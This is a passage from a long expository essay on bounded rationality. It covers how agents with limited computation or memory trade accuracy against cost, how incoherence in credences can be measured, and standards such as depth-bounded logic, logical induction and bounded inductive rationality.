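| Pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide by 2 only | 519 | 0.05 | 519 |
| Divide by primes below 100 | 914 | 1 | 913 |
| Divide by primes below 1,000 | 955 | 5 | 950 |
| Divide by primes below 10,000 | 975 | 32 | 943 |
| Divide by primes below 2<sup>20</sup> | 1,000 | about 2,060 | about −1,060 |

The last program is always right, but it costs more than the prize. The best program in the table stops at 1,000 and is wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

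The best program also depends on which numbers are likely to come up. If every number below 2<sup>40</sup> were equally likely, fewer than 4 per cent would be prime, and an agent could earn $925 on average by answering "not prime" without looking at the number. An agent that cared only about expected dollars would guess whenever it was more than 50.05 per cent confident in an answer, and pass otherwise. Halpern and Pass, however, expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers.

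Savage's problem with the digits of π arises here too, because mathematics determines whether a number is prime. Halpern and Pass deal with it by adding "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime. The agent can then have a credence of 0.5 that a number is prime. It can also be unsure how long a program will take to run, although that too is a mathematical fact.

When computation is limited, information that the standard theory treats as worthless can also have value. Suppose a safe containing a secret worth $1,000,000 has a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2<sup>20</sup> combinations. Its chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so the attempt is worth about $0.95. If the agent learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to succeed. The usual calculation gives those digits no value because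 it considers only how information changes beliefs about the secret, and learning the digits doesn't change those beliefs.

### When evidence is expensive to read

Wilson's agent ignored evidence because it had few memory states. Halpern and Pass show that an agent with plenty of memory may also ignore evidence if the computation needed to process it lowers the agent's utility.

In the earlier example of the 60 or 40 per cent coin, suppose the agent gains 1 for naming the coin correctly and loses 0.01 for each toss it reads. Its best program is to read until one side is four ahead and then stop. It reads about 13 tosses on average and is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Its answer depends entirely on early evidence, because it ignores every toss after it stops.

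Two such agents can reach opposite conclusions from the same tosses. Suppose Ada initially leans slightly towards the 60 per cent coin, as if she had already seen one extra head, and Ben leans equally towards the other coin. The coin lands heads three times and then tails six times. After the three heads, Ada's count is four heads ahead, so she stops reading. Ben's is only two heads ahead, so he continues, and the six tails put his count four tails ahead. If reading had been free, both would have read all nine tosses and favoured the 40 per cent coin.

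### A small machine in a changing world

These agents can stop reading because the coin never changes. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) studies an agent whose world occasionally switches between good and bad conditions. In each round the agent chooses between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that pays off in good conditions and loses in bad ones. It never sees its payoff, and it gets a signal about the conditions only when it takes the risky option.

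Their agent is a finite-state machine whose states form a row, numbered from 0:

1. In state 0 it plays safe. Since it then gets no signals, it moves to state 1 with a small fixed probability to find out whether conditions have improved.
2. In every other state it takes the risk. A strongly favourable signal moves it up a state, with some probability, unless it is already at the top.
3. A strongly unfavourable signal moves it down a state, with some probability.
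4. It ignores all weaker signals.

The saturable counter for the coins rarely left its end states. This machine has to leave its end states more readily, because what it learned earlier may no longer be true.

In one of their simulations, conditions changed with probability 0.001 per round, and the risky option paid 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Each round produced one of four signals, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good conditions and the reverse order in bad ones. The machine responded only to the first and last signals. An agent told the conditions in every round would average 0.5 per round, and one that always took the risk would average 0. The machine averaged more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two.

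Halpern and colleagues limit the number of states instead of charging for them, but they point out that a suitable price would lead an agent to choose a machine of a given size. The next table applies this to their example, with a price of 0.1 per round for each state after the first. It leaves out the delay after each change in conditions.

| States | Best chance of leaving state 0 | Average payoff | Payoff minus price |
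|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.389 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.441 | 0.041 |

At this price three states are best. The fourth would add 0.089 to the payoff and cost 0.1.

They also prove that machines of this kind approach the payoff of an agent that always knows the conditions, provided that the number of states grows and changes in the world become rarer even faster. The machine must also explore much more often than the world changes. But exploration must still become rare, because every exploratory risk in bad conditions has a negative expected payoff. The printed theorem omits this last condition.

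The machine has habits that look like biases. It mostly repeats what it did before, ignores moderate evidence and relies on a few recent signals. After a short run of bad luck it gives up the risky option, so it gets no evidence that this was a mistake. The model that best predicted people's choices in a contest run by Erev, Ert and Roth had similar features, including occasional exploration, inertia and a small sample of past observations. The resemblance is between two models, so it doesn't show that people run anything like this machine.

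### Poachers with small memories

Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, have similar machines compete. In each round, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. The poacher loses a point if they meet. Otherwise, he gains a point if there is a rhino at his site. Both players know the probability of a rhino at each site.

The poacher's memory holds M items, each recording a site the ranger visited. When it is full, he deletes an item at random to make room for a new one. He goes to the site with the highest expected payoff, assuming that the ranger visits each site in proportion to how often it appears in his memory. Because he doesn't store the order of the visits, the machine needs at most 4,004 states for four sites and ten items, whereas there are more than a million possible sequences of ten visits.

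With M = 1,000, both players came close to the game's equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. When the chances of a rhino at the four sites are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the equilibrium poacher visits the poorest site most often, about 31 per cent of the time, because the ranger concentrates on the others. With M = 10, the poacher came much closer to probability matching, which would mean visiting each site in proportion to its chance of a rhino (10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time).

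This poacher always takes the action that seems best, even when his choices look like probability matching, which psychologists often treat as a mistake. His sample of the ranger's visits is small, so by chance some sites look less guarded than they are. When two sites look safer than usual by the same amount, he prefers the one with more rhinos.

Liu and Halpern also let the poacher record each capture more than once to give it extra weight in his memory. With M = 1,000 for both players, this raised his average payoff from 0.098 to 0.165 when captures counted double and to 0.205 when they counted five times. Both are higher than the equilibrium payoff of about 0.10. Overweighting captures helps the poacher because the ranger tends to return to the same site. When the ranger's choices did not depend on the poacher's, all the poacher strategies they tested did about equally well.

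Ninety-four people then played the poacher online, for two games of 100 rounds each. Most of those who neither chose at random nor stayed at one site roughly matched probabilities. A machine with M = 2 that gave captures extra weight came closest to this group. A smaller group played more strategically and resembled a machine with M = 10 that gave captures no extra weight.

The machines resembled people much less in how they moved from one round to the next. People returned to the same site 35 per cent of the time after being caught and 49 per cent of the time after catching a rhino. The machine with M = 2 never returned after being caught, but returned 87 per cent of the time after a success. Both were more likely to return after a success, but the difference was much larger for the machine. Liu and Halpern also chose the memory size that best matched each group, so the similarity in how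 often people and machines visited each site is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### When the best program takes the worse action

Suppose a courier crosses a river every day. The tunnel is usually quickest, but it is partly closed twelve days a year, and on those days the bridge would save her 20 minutes. She has to check a timetable to find out whether today is one of those days, which takes a minute.

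| Program | Minutes spent checking per year | Minutes lost in the tunnel per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the tunnel | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Check, then choose | 365 | 0 | 365 |

Her best program is always to take the tunnel, even though the bridge would be faster on the twelve closure days. To know when to take the bridge, she would have to check for a closure every day, and the checks would take more time than they saved.

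This gap doesn't exist for an agent with free computation. The Bellman equation, a basic result about planning, implies that such an agent's best policy picks a best action in every situation. The forum post *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* concludes that, once computation matters, only a whole policy can be boundedly rational, not a single action. That goes a little too far, because we can still ask whether the best program would take a given action. The courier's tunnel trip on a closure day passes that test, though we can't find that out by comparing the tunnel with the bridge on that day.

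The same gap appears in the prime-number example. Halpern and Pass note that it matters whether the agent chooses its program before or after it sees the number. For any particular number, a program that just prints the right answer is correct and takes almost no computation. But the agent can't identify that program without working out whether the number is prime, so it needs one program that does well on all the numbers it might be given.

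The absent-minded driver's plan could look wrong to him once he reached an exit, but nothing the courier sees at the tunnel gives her a reason to change hers. If a colleague happens to mention the closure, she has the information without any effort and should take the bridge.

### Can a choice of costs excuse anything?

Resource-rational analysis applies this reasoning to psychology. Its general idea is that the mind balances accuracy against the effort of thinking. Ilut and Valchev (2020), in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, cite a 2020 survey by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths for this idea. Researchers look for the strategy that makes the best use of limited resources and compare it with what people do. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that giving extreme events extra weight improves decisions, much as extra weight on captures helped the poacher.

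One objection is that a researcher who can choose the costs freely can justify any behaviour. This is easy to prove in Halpern and Pass's framework. The researcher picks any program, sets its cost to zero and makes every other program cost more than the agent could ever gain. The chosen program is then optimal, however foolish it is.

In a study of status quo bias, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that Harvard professors who already had a health plan switched to a new option much less often than new colleagues chose it. Halpern and Pass plausibly explain this by the cost of analysing the alternatives. But the bias was sometimes stronger when there were more alternatives, so they add a starting cost that rises with the number of alternatives. They offer no independent evidence for this cost, so the explanation shows only that the framework can accommodate the finding.

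The best reply is to set the costs using one set of facts and test them on others. Ilut and Valchev do this with a model of people who find it hard to work out how much of their money to spend. These people can get a better estimate by thinking harder, which the model counts as a cost. They think less about familiar situations, so they can settle into bad habits. Ilut and Valchev chose the size of the cost to match a single fact, that the poorest fifth of Americans have almost no net wealth. The model then implied that people spend about 29 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 5 cents in the standard model. Estimates from data mostly range from 20 to 60 cents. For the richest fifth, the model implied 15 cents, compared with 4 in the standard model.

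This is a real test because Ilut and Valchev did not choose the price to match those spending figures. But they did choose the mathematical form of the cost, and another form might have fitted the figures as well.

Past choices alone may not distinguish two theories, so researchers can also change the costs and test whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) analyses an agent that incurs a cost to acquire information about a changing world. Its model fits choice data exactly as well as dynamic logit, a standard statistical model of repeated choices, but the two predict different behaviour when circumstances change.

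The objection therefore succeeds against explanations that add a computational cost only to fit the behaviour they explain. It does not refute the general approach, because a cost measured in one task can be tested in another and found wrong.

### When do these theories recommend inconsistency?

All these theories evaluate programs, so an inconsistency counts against an agent only if it makes the agent's program do worse. Suppose a shop's computer keeps separate stock lists for its website and its counter. Conflicts between the lists spoil one order in 1,000, and each spoiled order costs the shop $50, or $0.05 per order on average. The shop could prevent these losses by comparing the lists before each order.

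| Cost of comparing the lists, per order | What the theory says about tolerating conflicts |
|---|---|
| $0.02 | It forbids it, because the check is worth its price |
| $0.05 | It permits it, because both programs do equally well |
| $0.08 | It recommends it, because checking costs more than it saves |

The resources counted for checking have to include any extra memory, and the comparison must cover every available program. A program might use fewer resources by checking only the orders where a mistake would cause a large loss.

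Exact ties are rare, but these theories also permit inconsistency in other cases. Under Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, an agent is evaluated only by what it does in its environment, and its internal reasoning doesn't have to be logical. If two programs behave identically on the same machine, they are equally good even if one stores contradictory beliefs. Asymptotic bounded optimality permits still more, because a program can qualify even if it wastes half its machine's computing power. But it never provides a reason to prefer a program that tolerates inconsistency over a stricter one that also qualifies.

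A recommendation to tolerate conflicts is only a recommendation not to search for them. Once the shop's computer has found one, the search is already done, so it should correct the lists unless finding out which entry is right would take more computation than resolving the conflict is worth.

Halpern and Pass's framework is stricter about the credences an agent uses to choose its program. These credences can give weight to mathematical falsehoods, but they must add up to 1 over the listed states, and the framework doesn't count the computation needed to find them. Halpern and Pass acknowledge in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) that calculating such probabilities may itself take a lot of computation. If that computation counts too, the agent must first decide how much of it to do.

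## Which weaker standards of consistency can a limited reasoner meet?

Full coherence can take more computation than any reasoner has. Cherniak's minimal rationality is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't specify how many inconsistencies a reasoner has to remove.

More precise standards fall between the two. A reasoner might have to be as close to coherence as it can get, or free of every contradiction it could find with a fixed depth of reasoning. Or it might only have to prevent opponents with limited computing power from profiting from its mistakes forever.

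### Measuring incoherence

Suppose again that someone has credence 0.7 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.3 in "A and B", which implies that "A or B" has probability 1.1. One measure of her incoherence is the smallest total change that would make her credences coherent. Here it is 0.1, because she could raise the third credence to 0.4 or lower either of the others to 0.6.

Another measure is the largest loss a bookmaker could guarantee if no single bet may pay more than 1. He sells her bets on A and on B for 0.70 each, and buys a bet on "A and B" from her for 0.30. She pays a net 1.10, and the three bets together never return more than 1, so she loses at least 0.10. This matches the other measure. Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved in 2015 that the two always agree when the limits on the bets correspond to the weights on the changes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical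 Coherence* (2026) describes their result. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) also uses the smallest total change for conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the train runs if it snows.

Several different changes of 0.1 would make her coherent, so this measure doesn't determine a single correction. If we add up the squares of the changes instead, the only nearest coherent set is 0.667, 0.667 and 0.333, which moves each credence by 0.033. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives general conditions under which the nearest coherent credences are unique.

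The choice of measure matters in Savage's example of a digit of π. If someone gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, she would have to change her credences by a total of 1.8 to meet the strict standard. If she instead picked a digit at random and became certain of it, she would be 2 away with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, which also averages 1.8. So, measured by total change, admitting that she doesn't know is no better on average than guessing. If we sum the squared changes instead, her cautious credences are 0.9 away and the random guess averages 1.8, which seems a much better result. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) argues on other grounds for a family of measures that includes the squared one.

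A reasoner can also be incoherent over time. Suppose a program now gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 but predicts that this probability will average 0.5 after its next observation. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if D is the largest such gap for any outcome, a bookmaker can be sure of winning at most D/(1 + D) of the program's wealth. If D is 0.1, this is about 9 per cent. The loss shows that the two predictions conflict, but not that either is inaccurate.

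### Is it worth getting closer to coherence?

It isn't obvious that a reasoner who can't be fully coherent is better off being nearly coherent than badly incoherent. De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in 2018 that there is a way of approaching coherence that makes credences both more accurate and less open to Dutch books. The table shows the effect of moving the person's credences halfway to the nearest coherent ones by the squared measure, and then all the way.

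| Credences in A, B, "A and B" | Largest sure loss | Squared error if A, B or both are true | Squared error if neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700, 0.700, 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.6700 | 1.0700 |
| 0.683, 0.683, 0.317 | 0.05 | 0.6675 | 1.0342 |
| 0.667, 0.667, 0.333 | 0 | 0.6667 | 1.0000 |

Moving credences part of the way in a straight line towards any coherent set is guaranteed to reduce the largest sure loss by at least the same fraction. If that set is the nearest coherent one, the move also reduces the error, whatever is true. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the accuracy result to reasoners with infinitely many opinions.

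The argument supports some ways of becoming more coherent but not others. If she raised only her credence in "A and B", to 0.4, she would be fully coherent, but her error would rise from 0.67 to 0.74 if exactly one of A and B were true. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts much of Staffel's version of the argument but thinks it needs a small change.

The more coherent of two people can also have the worse credences. Someone with a credence of 1 that the earth is flat and 0 that it isn't is more coherent than someone with credences of 0.02 and 0.99 in the same two claims.

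Another objection concerns learning. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) points out that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more incoherent, depending on what it happens to learn. For example, suppose a traveller has these credences:

| | Train runs | Train doesn't run | Her credence in the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| No snow | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

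The first row adds up to 0.11 instead of 0.10, so she is only 0.01 from coherence. If it doesn't snow, she divides the second row by 0.90 and gets 0.9 and 0.1, which are coherent. But if it snows, she divides the first row by 0.10 and gets 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, so she is 0.1 from coherence. Rarer evidence would magnify the mistake more. A reasoner that wants to stay nearly coherent therefore has to keep correcting its credences as it learns.

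### Can a reasoner find out how incoherent it is?

Measuring incoherence can be as hard as achieving coherence. Linear programming can find the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, but in its simplest form it needs a variable for each row of the truth table. That change is zero exactly when the credences are already coherent, so measuring it also checks coherence. No method can therefore be fast in every case unless satisfiability is also easy.

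Measuring the distance only roughly doesn't help much. Suppose a reasoner is certain of every belief in a list. If the beliefs are consistent, the distance is 0. If they are inconsistent, each row of the truth table makes at least one of them false, so the total change needed is at least 1. A fast method for estimating the distance to within 0.4 would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

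Reducing incoherence is easier. The person with credences in A, B and "A and B" can correct those three without checking her other beliefs. Her other credences stay the same, so her total squared error falls whatever is true. The intractability objection therefore succeeds against a duty to know how incoherent one is, but not against a duty to reduce that incoherence.

But small repairs have limits. Suppose she also has, for each of A and B, a credence of 0.3 in its negation and 0.7 in an equivalent sentence. When she corrects the original three credences, her largest sure loss rises from 0.10 to 0.133, because the corrected credences disagree with the others. And if she is certain of all 27 beliefs in the chain from A to Z, her distance from coherence is 1, but any 26 of them are coherent, so she would find nothing to repair by checking smaller groups.

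### Contradictions within a fixed depth

Another standard requires a reasoner to avoid contradictions only up to a certain depth of reasoning. Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues developed a series of logics for this purpose, called depth-bounded Boolean logics. Depth is the number of nested suppositions a reasoner has to hold in mind at once.

At depth 0, the reasoner makes no suppositions. It applies simple rules to what it already accepts, such as inferring B from "A or B" and not-A. These rules are enough to find every contradiction among Horn clauses, including the one in the chain from A to Z.

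Suppose someone has four beliefs about a party: at least one of Ann and Bob is coming, if Ann comes then Bob will, if Bob comes then Ann will, and they are not both coming. At depth 0 nothing follows, because she has no settled belief about either of them. At depth 1 she can suppose that Ann is coming. Then Bob is coming too, which contradicts the fourth belief. If she supposes that Ann isn't coming, then Bob must be coming, so Ann must be too, which contradicts the supposition. Both suppositions fail, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

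Each further level lets the reasoner nest one more supposition inside the others. A conclusion follows at depth k + 1 if, for some claim, it follows at depth k both when the reasoner supposes the claim and when it supposes the negation. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) explains that every level includes all the inferences of the level below, and that the levels together make up ordinary logic. It also notes that depth 0 has no logical truths. Even "A or not-A" requires one supposition, so a reasoner at depth 0 need not be certain of it.

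A computer can check any fixed level in polynomial time. At depth 0, every useful step settles whether some part of one of the sentences is true, so the number of steps can't exceed the number of parts. At depth 1, the computer repeats this test twice for each claim it might suppose, once for the claim and once for its negation. If it considers only the atomic claims in the sentences, and there are n of them, depth 1 takes at most 2n tests and depth k at most (2n)<sup>k</sup>. For 100 atomic claims, this gives:

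| Depth | Number of depth-0 tests, at most | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a millionth of a second |
| 1 | 200 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 billion years |

So polynomial time is practical only for the first few levels. The computer uses modest memory, since it can reuse the same space for each test and needs to store only the current suppositions and what follows from them.

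This standard protects fully against inconsistencies that can be detected within the chosen depth, but not against deeper ones. A reasoner at depth 1 can tell that three pigeons don't fit into two holes, but the depth needed keeps rising as we add pigeons and holes. A person who can count sees the answer at once, so depth is a poor guide to what people find difficult.

### Prices that limited traders can't exploit

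The third approach starts from the Dutch book argument. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can exploit any reasoner by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. For example, someone with a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of π is sure to lose to a bookmaker who has computed that digit. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore proposed in *Logical Induction* that a reasoner should only have to resist bookmakers whose computing power is also limited.

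They describe the reasoner's credences as prices in a market, which works like this:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
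3. A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for buying and selling shares, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if it can write the rule for day n in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of n.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true. At each date, we consider every combination of truth values that the list of theorems hasn't yet ruled out by truth-table reasoning.
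5. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 0.50 a day until the proof appears. After that, it gains 0.50 a day without risk, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If it buys ten shares in P at 0.20 and ten in Q at 0.30, it spends 5. Once "P or Q" is on the list of theorems, its shares must be worth at least 10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

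### How the algorithm sets prices

Prices have to depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the prices. This circularity could make it impossible to stop a trader from profiting. For example, if a sentence says that its own price is below 0.50, a trader who buys it below 0.50 and sells it at 0.50 or more would always be right, and so would profit at any price.

Garrabrant and his colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. For example, a trader might buy 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, and sell when this number is negative. The algorithm can then set the price at 0.6, and the trader will do nothing. If a trader buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, and the trader pays as much as the share could be worth.

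When the algorithm prices many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> on day n, so the trader's total gain always stays below 1.

That deals with one trader, but the reasoner has to resist all of them. On day n, the algorithm takes the first n traders from a list that eventually includes every efficiently computable one. It makes copies of each with different limits on their losses and combines all their orders into one, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with higher limits. If any trader made unlimited gains, the combined trader would too, because a small fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the other traders' losses add up to a limited amount. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the combined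 trader's gains below 1, so no trader can exploit those prices.

### What a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor's credences become coherent in the limit. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could buy a share every day after its proof appeared and gain about 0.10 on each. Similar trades rule out every other violation of the laws of probability.

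A logical inductor can learn patterns before the proofs arrive, which is a more useful result than coherence in the limit alone. A reasoner could eventually get every provable sentence right just by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turned up. Suppose a program always produces 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. On day n, the inductor assigns a credence to the claim that the program will produce one of these numbers for input n. That credence approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take millions of days. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 0.1, which is the value Savage would have wanted.

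The same criterion gives logical inductors a form of trust in their own future beliefs. But they can't fully meet a standard Haim Gaifman suggested in 1964, that a reasoner should approach certainty in a generalisation about all numbers as it checks more and more of the cases. No computable method can do this for every generalisation and also become coherent in the limit.

### What the guarantee costs

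The algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it works out the combined trader's profit under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. For 138 independent sentences, there are 2^138 combinations, as many as the rows in Cherniak's truth table, and the algorithm may have to test an enormous number of lists each day. *Logical Induction* calls the running time "abysmal" but gives no exact figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices.

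It also gives no useful guarantee for any particular day. A trader can make only a limited profit in a limited time, so a logical inductor's prices could be absurd for the first million days. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose we could compute, for any theorem and any level below 1, such as 0.99, a date after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. We could then decide whether any given sentence was provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a level that the sentence's price was still below after the computed date. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide what is provable in arithmetic, so we can't compute such dates.

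*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The theory is therefore closer to a proof that a standard is possible than to advice for a limited reasoner.

The power of the traders is also somewhat arbitrary. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, says that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition. Traders given more time would find more patterns, and a reasoner would need more computation to resist them. A theorem in the forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* makes the choice look less important. It shows that an ordinary logical inductor's prices on certain increasingly distant days also resist traders that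 take exponential time.

### Testing choices instead of beliefs

A reasoner could use a logical inductor's credences to choose the action with the highest expected utility, but these credences may poorly predict what would happen if it took an action it never takes. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) evaluates an agent's choices directly. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

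The agent considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and promises a reward. The list might contain every program that fits in 8 megabytes, for example, or every program that runs within a certain time. The agent has to pass two tests:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to reject it. It has to have followed the hypothesis's advice in some rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

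Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a sure payment, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises that amount. The agent would always receive what this hypothesis promises, so it can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for a promise of 0.499, or any other promise below 0.5.

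The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 or the payment, whichever is higher. Since it must not overestimate, its rewards must be that high on average too. To earn that much, it must take the payment when it is above 0.5 and the bet when it is below, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The agent learns to do this without ever having a credence about a digit.

The tests also work when an option's value depends on the agent's own choice. For example, one option might pay 0.5, while a second pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact and always took the better option would face a contradiction, because whichever option it took, the other would be better. An agent that meets the two tests learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

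Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the winning hypothesis's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so the agent will eventually test it again.

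This takes only slightly more time than running the slowest hypotheses the agent considers, so it needs much less computation than logical induction. But the agent may learn extremely slowly. In one suggested schedule, hypothesis number i gets an allowance of 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list reliably delivers 0.5, and the tenth could deliver 0.9. The tenth would have to accumulate more than 0.5 before it could win an auction, which would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds. Another schedule might be faster in this case, but the theory guarantees good results only in the limit.

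The agent gets some protection against losing money. If it can efficiently identify an option that is guaranteed to pay a certain amount, it will eventually get at least that much on average. An agent that can decline a series of bets without a loss will therefore avoid Dutch books in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that the agent's beliefs are coherent, and they leave open whether a stronger version of their tests would require coherence.

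The tests also allow many outcomes when agents play against each other. Two such agents can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. For example, they can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

### Choosing a standard

| Standard | What it demands | Cost | Protection |
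|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate coherence | Credences close to coherent ones | Small repairs are cheap, but measuring the distance can be intractable | Lower error and smaller sure losses, immediately |
| Depth-bounded consistency | No contradictions up to depth k | Polynomial for each k, but steeply rising with k | All contradictions up to that depth, immediately |
| Logical induction | Prices that no efficient trader can exploit | Computable, but hopelessly slow | No unlimited losses to such traders |
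| Bounded inductive rationality | Good estimates and fair tests of rival hypotheses | Slightly more than running the hypotheses | Average rewards at least as high as efficiently identifiable guarantees, in the long run |

An agent with a fixed memory can use only the first two as they stand. The algorithms for the other two depend on the current day or round number, which takes more and more memory to store, like the clock in Cover's four-state machine. The logical induction algorithm must also track an ever-growing number of traders.

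All four standards depend on a choice that Carr would call conventional, such as how to measure distance or which opponents to resist. The choice of depth is the least troublesome, because a reasoner that moves to a deeper level keeps all the protection it had before. A change of measure, however, can reverse the ranking of two reasoners. For example, someone with credences of 0.54 in both A and not-A is closer to coherence than the person with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 if we measure total change (0.08 against 0.10) or squared change (0.0032 against 0.0033). She is further away if we count only the largest change to any one credence (0.04 against 0.033).

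## How well can an agent with limited memory model itself?

Several of the agents described so far would do better if they knew how they worked. A juror who forgets the reasons against her view could correct for that bias if she knew about it. Wilson's three-state agent can judge how far to trust its memory only because it knows its own rule. An agent's self-model is the information it holds about its own program, present memory state or future behaviour.

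An agent can store its whole program, but it can't always store a complete description of its present memory state or predict what it will do next.

### Its own program

It might seem that no program could contain its own full text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this by using the same piece of text twice. Here is a version in English:

> Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

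Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line. The quoted words only have to be copied, so they don't need to contain a further copy. Programs that print their own text in this way are called quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. For any task that a computer can perform on the text of a program, some program performs that task on its own text. Suppose the task is to count characters:

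1. Write a program Q that takes any text x, forms the longer text "run x on the text x", and counts the characters in that longer text.
2. Let E be the program "run Q on the text Q", with Q's full text written out both times.
3. When E runs, Q forms the text "run Q on the text Q". This is the text of E, so E has counted its own characters.

The same construction works for a program that looks for errors in its own text or estimates its own speed. It also takes little memory, since E is only about twice as long as Q. A computer that can read its own program memory doesn't need the second copy.

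An agent with limited memory can have a perfect copy of its own program but may not be able to work out what the program will do.

### Its whole memory state

An agent's memory keeps changing as it runs, even if its program stays the same. Suppose an agent has three bits of memory and uses two of them as a register that describes the state of all three. Three bits have eight possible states, but the register can hold only four messages, so some states must share a message. In an agent with a million bits of memory and a 1,000-bit register, each message has to cover 2<sup>999,000</sup> states on average.

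This argument assumes that the register is only part of the memory, that all eight states can occur, and that the message describes the memory as it is while the register holds the message. An agent can get around the limit if one of these assumptions fails, but each way of doing so has a drawback. If the third bit is always a copy of the first, only four states occur and the register can identify each of them, but the three bits then store only as much information as two. If the agent inspects its bits one after another, it can learn the value of each, but it can't hold all the results at once unless it writes them down somewhere, such as on paper, which then becomes part of its memory.

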